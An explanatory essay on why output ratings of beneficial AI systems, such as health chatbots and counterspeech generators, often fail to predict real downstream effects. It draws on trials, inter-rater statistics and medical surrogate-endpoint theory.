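# Evaluating Beneficial AI Interventions by Their Downstream Effects

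## What separates a good output from a good effect

Charities, hospitals, governments and technology companies use AI systems for work they consider socially beneficial, such as answering hateful posts, correcting false claims, supporting people with depression or advising patients. Most of these systems now rely on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in response to text. The text is a means of changing the beliefs, behaviour or health of the people who receive it.

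An *output rating* is a score that people, or another model, give to a system's text without observing the text's effect on its recipients. A *downstream outcome* is a change in the recipients' beliefs, behaviour or health after they receive the text. Evaluators often use output ratings as a *proxy* for downstream outcomes because ratings are cheaper and faster to collect. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 articles and found this practice to be widespread. In 52 of the articles no people took part, and in another 85 they took part only to rate the chatbot's replies or to supply material for comparison. The other 149 measured something about people, though about half of those studies enrolled fewer than 100 participants.

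A trial in Kenya collected both kinds of measure for the same system. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a critical concern. In the trial, the tool ran on the May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in summer 2026, gives results for 9,347 patients at 16 clinics. The trial randomly assigned clinicians to use the same record system with the tool on or off.

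The output ratings were good. An expert panel read 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Experts also graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. (Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the grades for the notes are partly grades for the tool's own text.)

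Patients' health hardly differed between the groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, at about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient.

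Part of the explanation is probably that clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. They fully followed it in 19.5% of the red-alert cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The panel thought that the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unheeded alerts do not explain the whole result, though. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little to improve, and Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

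A single visit can matter enormously to one family and still barely change an average over thousands of patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a Penda clinician, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a congenital heart defect, and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day the child would have gone home.

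### The chain from output to outcome

For a text to do lasting good, a model has to write it, a platform or clinic has to deliver it, and the recipient has to read it, believe it, act on it and keep acting on it. An output rating assesses only the writing, and people can drop out at every later step.

When the system is a chatbot, even the quality of the output depends on the recipient, because the reply is only as good as what the user typed. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. Versions that interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead, judged against the diagnosis that participants later reported from a healthcare provider. This is still an output rating, though taken under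 realistic conditions. It scores the list of diagnoses but doesn't measure whether anyone made a better decision because of it.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) scored the answers people gave after talking to a model. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning to compare GPT-4o with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. When people used the models to answer the same questions, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Users gave the models less complete questions than the test did, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes. Someone choosing between the two models by test scores would have picked the better one but greatly overestimated how much more it would help users.

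The text then has to reach a reader. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that an earlier version of AI Consult was used in only about 60% of visits. Use can be much lower when it is left to patients. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a medical chatbot to patients who had booked an appointment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Patients opened it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17%.

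Reading advice does not guarantee a better decision. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people in Germany a description of real symptoms and asked whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a dedicated symptom app, and decided again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

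Both systems had looked promising on output. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases alone, and the same group's earlier work had found some LLMs slightly more accurate than laypeople. The outcome matched the output rating for Ada but not for ChatGPT. The problem with ChatGPT's advice was mostly in minor complaints. Among cases fit for self-care, correct decisions fell from 16.3% to 8.1% after ChatGPT's advice but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% after Ada's. A limitation is that participants saw a finished reply to a standard prompt from March 2024 or earlier and could not ask ChatGPT anything further.

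The Sichuan trial also followed what patients and doctors did, and for how long. Nobody rated the quality of the chatbot's replies, but Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the replies' stance. The replies attached warnings to most mentions of medicines and recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients' care then shifted in the same direction. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share including a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. In the following months, the increase in testing largely persisted, at 1.6 points, while the drop in prescribing faded. It is unclear whether any of these changes benefited patients. Overprescription is well documented in China, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed, and some of the tests may have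 wasted money.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose that 90% of a system's replies are good, that recipients read 50% of them, that 20% of readers believe the reply and act on it, and that half of those persist. Each percentage applies only to the people left over from the step before, so the percentages multiply:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.045

Only 4.5% of the system's replies have a lasting good effect, even though its output rating is 90%. The table shows the result of changing one or two of the numbers at a time.

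| Invented scenario | Good | Read | Acted on | Persisted | Lasting good effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Better replies | 95% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 4.75% |
| Flawless replies | 100% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Half as many readers | 90% | 25% | 20% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Better but longer replies | 95% | 45% | 20% | 50% | 4.3% |

Raising quality from 90% to 95% adds a quarter of a percentage point, and even perfection adds only half a point, because there was so little room left. Halving the readership halves the effect. In the last row the developer has improved the replies by making them longer, a few readers have given up, and the system does less good than before while its output rating goes up. (If only 30% of replies were good to begin with, work on the text would pay off much better.)

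This arithmetic counts only successes, but bad replies can have lasting effects too. Suppose the 10% of replies that are not good are actively harmful, and people read and follow them as often as good ones. Then 0.5% of all replies do lasting harm. If one harm is as bad as ten benefits are good, every 1,000 replies produce 45 units of benefit and 50 of harm, and the system is worse than nothing. Raising the share of good replies from 90% to 95% then matters a great deal, because it halves the harm and moves the balance from 5 units below zero to 22.5 above.

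The assumption that people follow bad advice as readily as good is plausible. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians graded 150 AI-written answers to medical questions and rated 44% of them low in accuracy. Laypeople who saw a selection of these answers found the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and said they would probably follow the inaccurate advice. These were stated intentions about an old model's answers, so we don't know what people would actually have done.

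### How trials measure an effect

Another gap in the worked example is that it counts people who acted after reading a reply, including some who would have done the same without it. To find the effect, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers can answer this with a *randomised trial*, in which they assign people to conditions by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the conditions. Researchers sometimes randomise whole groups instead of individuals, as in Kenya, where all of a clinician's patients were in the same condition. A *field experiment* is a randomised trial in a place where people ordinarily act, such as a live social media platform or, in the Sichuan case, a working hospital.

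When few people use a tool, it matters who is being compared. Chen and colleagues compared everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who did not, whether or not they opened it. They found a drop of 4.6 points in prescribing, which a hospital can use to predict the effect of offering the tool. If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole drop came from the 17% who used it, or about 27 points per user (4.6 divided by 0.17). Comparing users with non-users directly would have been misleading, since the users were younger and more often employed.

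A *passive control* is a comparison group that receives nothing during the study, often people on a waiting list. An *active control* group receives an alternative, such as a leaflet, a web resource or a neutral chat. Comparison with a passive control shows whether the system is better than no system, while an active control shows whether it is better than something else people could have had, which is usually a harder test. In the German trial, ChatGPT's advice was no better than participants' own first judgement and clearly worse than Ada's.

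An *effect size* is the difference between groups, often divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individuals' scores spread. Dividing by the SD gives *d*, which lets readers compare trials that used different scales. If two groups differ by 3 points on a depression questionnaire whose SD is 10, *d* = 0.3. For outcomes that either happen or do not, researchers more often report the difference in percentage points.

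*Preregistration* means that researchers publicly file their outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, they can search through many outcomes and report whichever one happened to change. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, point out that machine learning conferences do not require preregistration. Wilder and Zhou also ask researchers to work out beforehand how small an effect their sample could detect, and to justify their choice of outcome. Health messaging projects, for example, sometimes measure whether people engage with the messages, because tracking their health is harder. Even a flawlessly randomised trial of this kind can leave unmeasured whether the messages improved anyone's health.

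### What output ratings do well

The case for relying on output ratings is still strong, most obviously because they cost less. Chang and colleagues could test the two models alone by collecting 50 answers per question from software, but to test them with users they had to recruit and pay 650 people for the main study. The gap is even wider in medicine. Simulations that Sam Waton and Jishnu Das shared with the Kenyan researchers indicated that detecting a modest difference in outcomes as rare as hospitalisation or death could take more than 100,000 patients.

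Ratings are also fast and repeatable. A developer can score a new model on last month's questions the same day, whereas the Kenyan results came out about a year after the release of the model they describe. A developer can also rate a model before anyone has decided where to deploy it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluations of the model itself from evaluations of its effects on people and society. Its survey covers only evaluations of the model itself, partly because developers can often run them without knowing the application.

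Most importantly, ratings can catch dangerous text before it reaches anyone. The panel in Kenya judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A problem of that size could not have shown up in the trial's health outcomes, because only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went to hospital, and reviewers linked none of those events to the tool.

Audits of real conversations are much more worrying. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers users in four countries of the Global South and classes 33–48% of replies about symptoms and care as high-risk, compared with 8–12% for general health information. In every country, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk reply. The audit does not show how many of them acted on it, but a developer would probably not want to wait for a trial to find out. It also scored each reply twice, once in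 isolation and once in light of the information the model could have had about the user, because advice that is harmless for one person can be dangerous for another.

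## How people and models rate outputs

*Counterspeech* is a direct reply to a hateful post, meant to make the post's author or onlookers reconsider. AI-written counterspeech is a good example of how output ratings work because researchers have scored it in nearly every way available, from counting shared words to asking an LLM for a grade. None of these scores comes from the person who wrote the hateful post.

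### Similarity to a reference text

The cheapest method compares a system's reply with a *reference*, a person's earlier reply to the same post. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that "doctor" and "physician" count as near matches. Each metric produces a single score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher when the texts match more closely.

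Suppose the reference is "Immigrants commit fewer crimes than people born here". The reply "Immigrants commit more crimes than people born here" shares seven of the reference's eight words, so it scores 0.875 on single-word ROUGE. "Newcomers are less likely to break the law" makes the same point as the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores 0. BERTScore would give the reply about newcomers some credit, but it would probably still give a high score to the reply that reverses the meaning.

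In a real example from *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a post complains that a neighbourhood is never quiet again once headscarves appear. One reply from GPT-3.5 defended headscarves as a personal choice of clothing, while another addressed the stereotype about Muslims behind the complaint. The clothing reply scored 0.34 on single-word ROUGE and the other scored 0.08. But people preferred the reply about the stereotype, and so did an LLM judge, which gave it 5 out of 5 for relevance and the clothing reply 2.

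Automatic scores that compare a reply with the one in the dataset often agree poorly with experts' ratings. A *rank correlation* measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. When Hengle and colleagues compared automatic scores with experts' ratings of relevance, the rank correlation was 0.20 for a common version of ROUGE, 0.22 for BERTScore and −0.09 for the four-word version of BLEU. A hateful post has many good replies, so an excellent reply may not resemble the one in the dataset.

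Researchers also apply the same formulas without a reference. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) built 36 versions of a counterspeech system on Llama 2, a 2023 model. They measured a reply's relevance by its overlap with the toxic post, and its personalisation partly by its overlap with the poster's earlier comments. They combined these scores with others, such as readability and toxicity, into an overall ranking. About 4,800 people then rated replies from seven of the versions.

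The automatic ranking of the seven systems was mostly opposite to the human one. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was −0.71 when BERTScore measured similarity and raters saw the conversation context. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely, so here the rankings disagreed on 18 of the 21 pairs of systems. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation was about zero with ROUGE and raters who saw no context. No version of the automatic ranking was a usable guide to what people preferred.

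For example, a version trained further on counterspeech and Reddit conversations ranked among the best on the automatic scores. But about 91% of its replies had no recognisable mark of moderation, such as an appeal to a norm or a request to the author, and 9% were themselves toxic.

### Ratings on a scale

A *Likert scale* is a numbered scale, such as 1 to 5, on which a person rates one quality of a text. The rater sees the hateful post, the reply and a definition of the quality. A good reply can get a high rating even if it looks like no other, so Likert ratings avoid the main weakness of similarity scores.

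The CSEval dataset is probably the most thorough example for counterspeech. It contains 2,223 hateful messages, 4,318 replies written by people and 7,926 replies generated by five systems, including GPT-4. Five experts who had published or written theses on hate speech or counterspeech rated replies on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the expert judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the reply addresses the theme of the post | 1–5 |
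| Coherence | Whether its arguments are specific, consistent and counter the prejudice | 1–5 |
| Aggressiveness | How confrontational or abusive it is | 1–5, lower is better |
| Suitableness | Whether someone could use it without editing | 1–3 |

Experts needed practice to apply even these definitions consistently. Hengle and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha averaged 0.47 in the first round and rose to 0.68 on new examples after the experts discussed their differences. In the last round, each expert rated a separate set, so most scores in the dataset come from one expert.

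Suitableness remained the most contentious dimension. It is also the closest of the four to a downstream outcome, since the experts were supposed to consider the reply's potential impact on a listener. They had to guess at that impact because they had no listener to observe.

Cima and colleagues asked raters for a similar guess more directly, having them score how likely a reply was to bring the toxic author back in a more civil manner and how likely it was to steer the whole conversation back to civility. Giving the model the preceding messages and the user's comment history raised the first score slightly in one of the two experiments, along with the reply's perceived adequacy. The researchers call this perceived persuasiveness because they didn't measure whether an author became more civil.

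The ratings also depended on who gave them and what they knew. Individual raters' scores had very little consistency, and most fell in the middle or upper part of the scale. Older raters gave somewhat lower scores. Raters who saw the conversation and a summary of the user gave higher scores on most dimensions than those who saw only the post and reply, even for a system that had not used that information. Averaging thousands of ratings can remove much of this noise, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that most raters share about what persuades people.

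### Choosing between two replies

In a *pairwise* comparison, a rater sees two replies and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The rater doesn't have to decide whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4. But the result is less informative than a score, because it doesn't show how much better the winner is or whether both replies were insulting. The number of pairs also grows quickly when every system is compared with every other, from 45 for 10 systems to 190 for 20.

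Researchers can rank systems by combining the results of many such contests. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024), in *A LLM-based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, ran a tournament judged by JudgeLM, a language model trained to compare texts. The results had a correlation of 0.88 with human preferences. The choice of judge still mattered, because one of the leading systems dropped closer to its rival with larger versions of JudgeLM.

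### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is an LLM prompted to score texts or choose between them. It receives much the same material as a human rater, costs far less than an expert, and spares people hours of reading hateful posts.

How closely an LLM's ratings match experts' depends on the model and the prompt. Hengle and colleagues developed a procedure in which an LLM studies examples of expert ratings and drafts scoring instructions. The procedure keeps the drafts whose scores best match the experts', then shows the LLM the worst mismatches and has it revise. For relevance, this raised GPT-4's rank correlation with experts from 0.53 to 0.69, but Llama 3's only from 0.33 to 0.34. Because the procedure improves agreement with experts, it will also lead the LLM to repeat their mistakes where they are wrong about what works.

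Correlation can also hide large differences in scores. If an expert scores three replies 1, 2 and 3, and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is perfect even though no reply gets the same score from both. Raw agreement, the percentage of matching answers, can mislead too, because a judge can get a high percentage by always giving the most common answer.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

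κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert calls 80 of 100 replies suitable. Judge A also calls 80 suitable, though not quite the same 80. Judge B calls all 100 suitable.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say suitable | 70 | 80 |
| Only the expert says suitable | 10 | 0 |
| Only the judge says suitable | 10 | 20 |
| Both say unsuitable | 10 | 0 |
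| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0 |

For Judge A, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for "suitable" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for "unsuitable", or 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Judge B matches the expert just as often but has a kappa of 0, because it would have given the same answers without reading anything. By a common convention, kappa up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. For numbered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

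*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) uses kappa to compare the CSEval experts with 12 open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run. Each model judged up to 1,400 human-written replies on the four dimensions with three styles of prompt, giving 144 combinations of model, prompt and dimension.

When the models scored one reply at a time, the best weighted kappa was 0.19, from Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence when given a few examples. Without examples, the same model had a rank correlation of 0.42, so its ranking of the replies partly matched the experts' ranking, but its scores often differed from theirs. Only 38 of the 144 combinations did better than random scoring plausibly could, and no model beat chance on suitableness. Four of the models scored almost exactly as Judge B did, giving every reply the same score in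 47 of their 48 combinations.

Pairwise comparison improved agreement a little. For replies to the same post, the best kappa was 0.25, again from Qwen on coherence. It rose to 0.35 when the researchers inferred Qwen's preferences from its separate scores for each reply instead of using its direct choices. A developer who assumes that direct comparison is always more accurate could therefore be losing information.

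These results probably understate what LLM judges can do now. The tests included no models newer than early 2025 and no closed models such as GPT-4, and the judges had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The coherence ratings also left little variation for a judge to detect, because experts had given 95% of the replies a 1 or a 2 out of 5. Those scores are oddly low for the dataset's own reference answers. A current frontier model might agree with the experts considerably more, but that would need to be tested.

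### Why agreement among judges proves little

In the test, some models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. When OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B compared replies to the same post for coherence, their kappa was 0.76, while OLMo's kappa with the experts on the same task was 0.21. The gap was wider for suitableness. With one style of prompt, OLMo and Qwen reached 0.75 with each other, while OLMo's agreement with the experts was about zero.

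The models' agreement of 0.76 shows that they apply a similar standard, but not that the standard is *valid*. A developer who had only the models' answers could easily have mistaken it for a sign of quality. LLMs learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers train them towards similar styles, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If every judge favours long, courteous replies, they will all approve of a courteous lecture, even one so patronising to the person who wrote the hateful post that they respond by posting something worse. Adding more judges with the same preference would make the verdict look more reliable without making it more likely to be correct.

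Similarity scores have the same problem. Cima and colleagues recalculated their automatic scores with ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore and got closely matching rankings, nearly all of which conflicted with people's ratings.

Disagreement is more informative. If two judges pick different winners on the same criterion, at least one of them is wrong, and Alali and colleagues suggest using such cases to decide which replies a person should check. (Gaps between models and experts were much smaller when the models scored replies singly, partly because so many of them gave every reply the same score.)

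Low agreement with experts counts against a judge only to the extent that the experts are right, and five people trained in the same field can also make the same mistake. If they all overestimate how much facts sway a hostile reader, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will overestimate it too.

### Ranking systems with imperfect raters

Developers often don't need a correct score for every reply, only a way to choose between systems. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, argue that a rater with many errors can still rank systems correctly, which answers some of the pessimism above.

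Suppose system A uses facts in 90% of its replies and system B in 60%. If a *classifier*, a program that sorts texts into categories, misses 30% of the factual replies from each system, it will report 63% for A and 42% for B. Both figures are too low, but the order is right. The order can be wrong when the classifier's error rate differs between systems. If A words its facts unusually and the classifier misses 60% of its factual replies, A's figure falls to 36%, below B's 42%.

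Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect four strategies in counterspeech (stating facts, denouncing hate, showing empathy and pointing out hypocrisy) and the reply's stance towards the hateful speaker. They had six LLMs write replies with or without each attribute. Two experts labelled 100 replies per attribute from each LLM, and the researchers checked whether the classifiers ranked the LLMs in the same order as the experts did.

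For three attributes, the classifiers ranked the systems much as the experts did. Kendall's tau was 0.97 for denouncing and 0.87 for both facts and hypocrisy, where 0.87 means ordering 14 of 15 pairs of systems as the experts did. The hypocrisy classifier ranked systems this well even though it was the worst at labelling individual replies. Its F1 score was only 0.64 out of 1, where F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how many of its finds are correct. The empathy classifier had an F1 score of 0.81, but its ranking was unreliable, as was the stance classifier's. Accuracy on single replies was therefore a poor guide to which classifiers could rank systems, and the only way to find out was to compare their rankings with the experts'.

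Averaging over hundreds of replies cancels errors that fall on all systems alike, which helps explain why the tournament's correlation is 0.88 even though the kappas for individual replies are low. It would be reasonable to use such a judge to shortlist models, but unwise to let it decide alone whether to send someone a particular reply.

The experts in this study labelled whether each reply contained the intended attribute. The top system for empathy is therefore the one that best produced or withheld empathy on request. This ranking does not measure whether empathetic replies reduce hate, so it can be correct and still differ from a ranking of the systems by their effect on readers.

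### When "effectiveness" is a label

Some studies rate effectiveness, but the rating is usually a judgement about the text. *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2023) compared ways of generating replies to hate speech and asked participants separately about quality, effectiveness and preference. The quality ratings predicted which replies people preferred, but perceived effectiveness did not. Optimising for preference could therefore lead a developer away from the replies that participants expected to work. The effectiveness ratings were also only expectations, because the study did not track how people who post hate speech behaved after reading the replies.

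Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, defined effectiveness by six features of a reply: clarity, evidence, emotional appeal, rebuttal, adaptation to the audience and fairness. They labelled 4,214 pairs of hateful posts and replies. A reply got the top mark for evidence if it contained several pieces of supporting information, and for fairness if it was respectful. Replies by experts averaged 1.62 across the six features, while replies by ordinary Twitter users averaged 1.34.

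A classifier trained on these labels reached an average F1 score of 0.96. Part of that score was easy to reach because about 99% of the replies had the same label for audience adaptation, so always giving that label would have scored almost perfectly on that category. Classifiers trained on the experts' replies and tested on the Twitter users', or the reverse, averaged about 0.66 at best.

The paper's choice of features is sensible, and it draws on research in argumentation and persuasion to support it, but it doesn't test whether replies with high marks work better than replies with low ones. Damo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to find out whether such replies change beliefs, build empathy for the people under attack or reduce hateful posting. The 2024 survey *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* found only one study in the field that had gone beyond scoring the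 generated text, though researchers have since run a field experiment with LLM-written replies.

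## When a rating can predict an outcome

Medical researchers have long relied on proxies, which they call *surrogate endpoints*. In a cancer trial, they may measure tumour size instead of survival because tumour size changes sooner. Their experience is a good guide to when output ratings can be trusted.

The best-known failure involved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. Many people who have had a heart attack get extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppress them, so doctors hoped the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo. It randomised only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, which served as the surrogate.

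Over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) advises against both drugs for heart attack patients whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress the beats at first.

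*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the *surrogate paradox* as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. In counterspeech, the equivalent would be a style of reply that raters prefer but that provokes more hateful posts.

### Prentice's criterion

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, trace the formal theory of surrogates to the biostatistician Ross Prentice. In 1989 Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for its effect on the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

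P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change our prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs did not meet this condition. Patients who took them had fewer extra beats but died more often, so the drugs must have done harm that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

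For output ratings, Prentice's criterion requires that two replies rated 4 have the same expected effect, whichever system wrote them. The criterion can fail if recipients react to any feature that raters overlook, such as a faintly condescending tone. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic, even for medical surrogates.

When the criterion fails, a surrogate may still point in the right direction. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways it can point in the wrong direction. The simplest is a harmful side effect that bypasses the surrogate, as with the heart drugs. Another is *confounding*, where something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, a mildly hateful post may be easier to answer well, and its author may be less likely to post again whatever reply they get. Good replies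 would then be associated with good outcomes without causing them.

The third can happen even when a better surrogate does cause a better outcome. Suppose that 100 people read a new style of reply in place of an old one. Ninety of them are mild readers who like the new style 1 point more, but their opinion of a reply doesn't affect what they post. The other 10 are hostile readers who like it 2 points less, and each point lost leads a hostile reader to write one more hateful post. The average opinion rises by 0.7 points, but the group writes 20 more hateful posts. Liking a reply more didn't make anyone post more hate, but all of the gain in opinion came from readers whose posting doesn't depend on it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that knowing the surrogate has a beneficial average effect on the outcome is not enough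 to exclude the paradox.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together do exclude it:

- Within each treatment group, people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range, and not only on average.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

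An evaluator who has only ratings can check only the second condition. The first and third require outcome data, and the third requires it for the new system, which is the data the evaluator hoped to avoid collecting.

### Correlation among people and among systems

Researchers often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with the outcome, but the correlation among individuals can have the opposite sign from the correlation among interventions. Weir and Taylor describe separate measures for the two. The individual-level measure shows whether patients with better proxy values have better outcomes, and the trial-level measure shows whether treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the outcome more. Only the trial-level correlation helps someone choose a treatment or decide which AI system to deploy.

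Suppose raters score replies from 1 to 5, and researchers count the hateful posts that each recipient writes over the next month. Replies in style A have an average rating of 3.0, and their recipients write an average of 8.0 hateful posts. Within a style, each extra rating point is associated with 0.5 fewer posts. A developer proposes style B, which has an average rating of 4.0. Because that is one point higher, an analyst predicts an average of 7.5 posts. The developer then runs a randomised trial, and recipients of style B write an average of 9.0 posts.

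| Rating of the reply | Hateful posts after style A | Hateful posts after style B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

In both columns, a higher rating goes with fewer posts, so the analyst was right about the correlation. But at every rating, people write 1.5 more posts after style B than after style A, which violates Prentice's criterion. Perhaps style B lectures people in a way that bothers recipients but not raters. The improvement in rating corresponds to at most half a post fewer per person, too little to offset the extra 1.5. If the developer sends style B to 10,000 people, they will write 10,000 more hateful posts than they would have after style A, whereas the analyst predicted 5,000 fewer.

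Estimating the trial-level correlation takes many trials, because each comparison between styles supplies only one data point. Collecting more ratings of these two styles would not have helped. A million rated replies in style A would give a very precise estimate of the 0.5 but no information about the 1.5.

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the National Health Service should fund, says in guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor that a patient-level association between a surrogate and the final outcome is not sufficient on its own. It recommends combining results from multiple trials to see how effects on the surrogate relate to effects on the final outcome.

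Weir and Taylor also describe the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify concluding that the outcome improves too. If past trials of counterspeech put this threshold at 0.8 rating points, then a new system's 0.3-point gain over the old one would not be enough to conclude that it improves the outcome, however many raters agreed on the gain.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

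So far the evaluator has been comparing two systems. Developers often use ratings to select from many candidates, for example by generating 100 replies and sending the one an LLM judge scores highest. Selection makes the strength and sign of the correlation between ratings and outcomes matter much more.

Suppose that ratings and outcomes are *jointly normal*. This means roughly that both follow bell curves and that the average outcome changes with the rating along a straight line. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between rating and outcome among the candidates, with the outcome scored so that higher is better. If the chosen output has a rating z SDs above the average, then:

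expected gain in outcome = ρ × z SDs

The highest-rated of 100 candidates has a rating about 2.5 SDs above average. If the correlation ρ between ratings and outcomes is 0.2, its expected outcome is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 SDs above average.

| Correlation ρ | Best of 10 (z ≈ 1.5) | Best of 100 (z ≈ 2.5) | Best of 10,000 (z ≈ 3.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3 SD | +0.5 SD | +0.8 SD |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
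| −0.2 | −0.3 SD | −0.5 SD | −0.8 SD |

In the top row, the rating has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. It accounts for only 4% of the variation in outcomes, but selecting on it still gives a fifth of the gain that a perfect rating would. In the bottom row, the correlation is −0.2, so a developer who selects harder does more damage. The ratings of the selected outputs are equally high in all three rows.

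The developer also could not reliably tell whether ρ is 0.2 or −0.2 by trying out a handful of top-rated replies. The best-rated of 100 replies still turns out worse than average about 30% of the time when ρ is 0.2, and better than average about 30% of the time when ρ is −0.2.

Selection also can't achieve much when all the candidates have nearly the same effect. If their effects on monthly hateful posts have an SD of 0.1 posts per recipient, a gain of half an SD means one fewer post a month for every 20 recipients.

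*Goodhart's law* holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The formula already implies a mild version of this effect. The winning reply's rating is 2.5 SDs above average, but its expected outcome is only 0.5 SDs above, so the rating greatly overstates how good the reply is even though the correlation has not changed.

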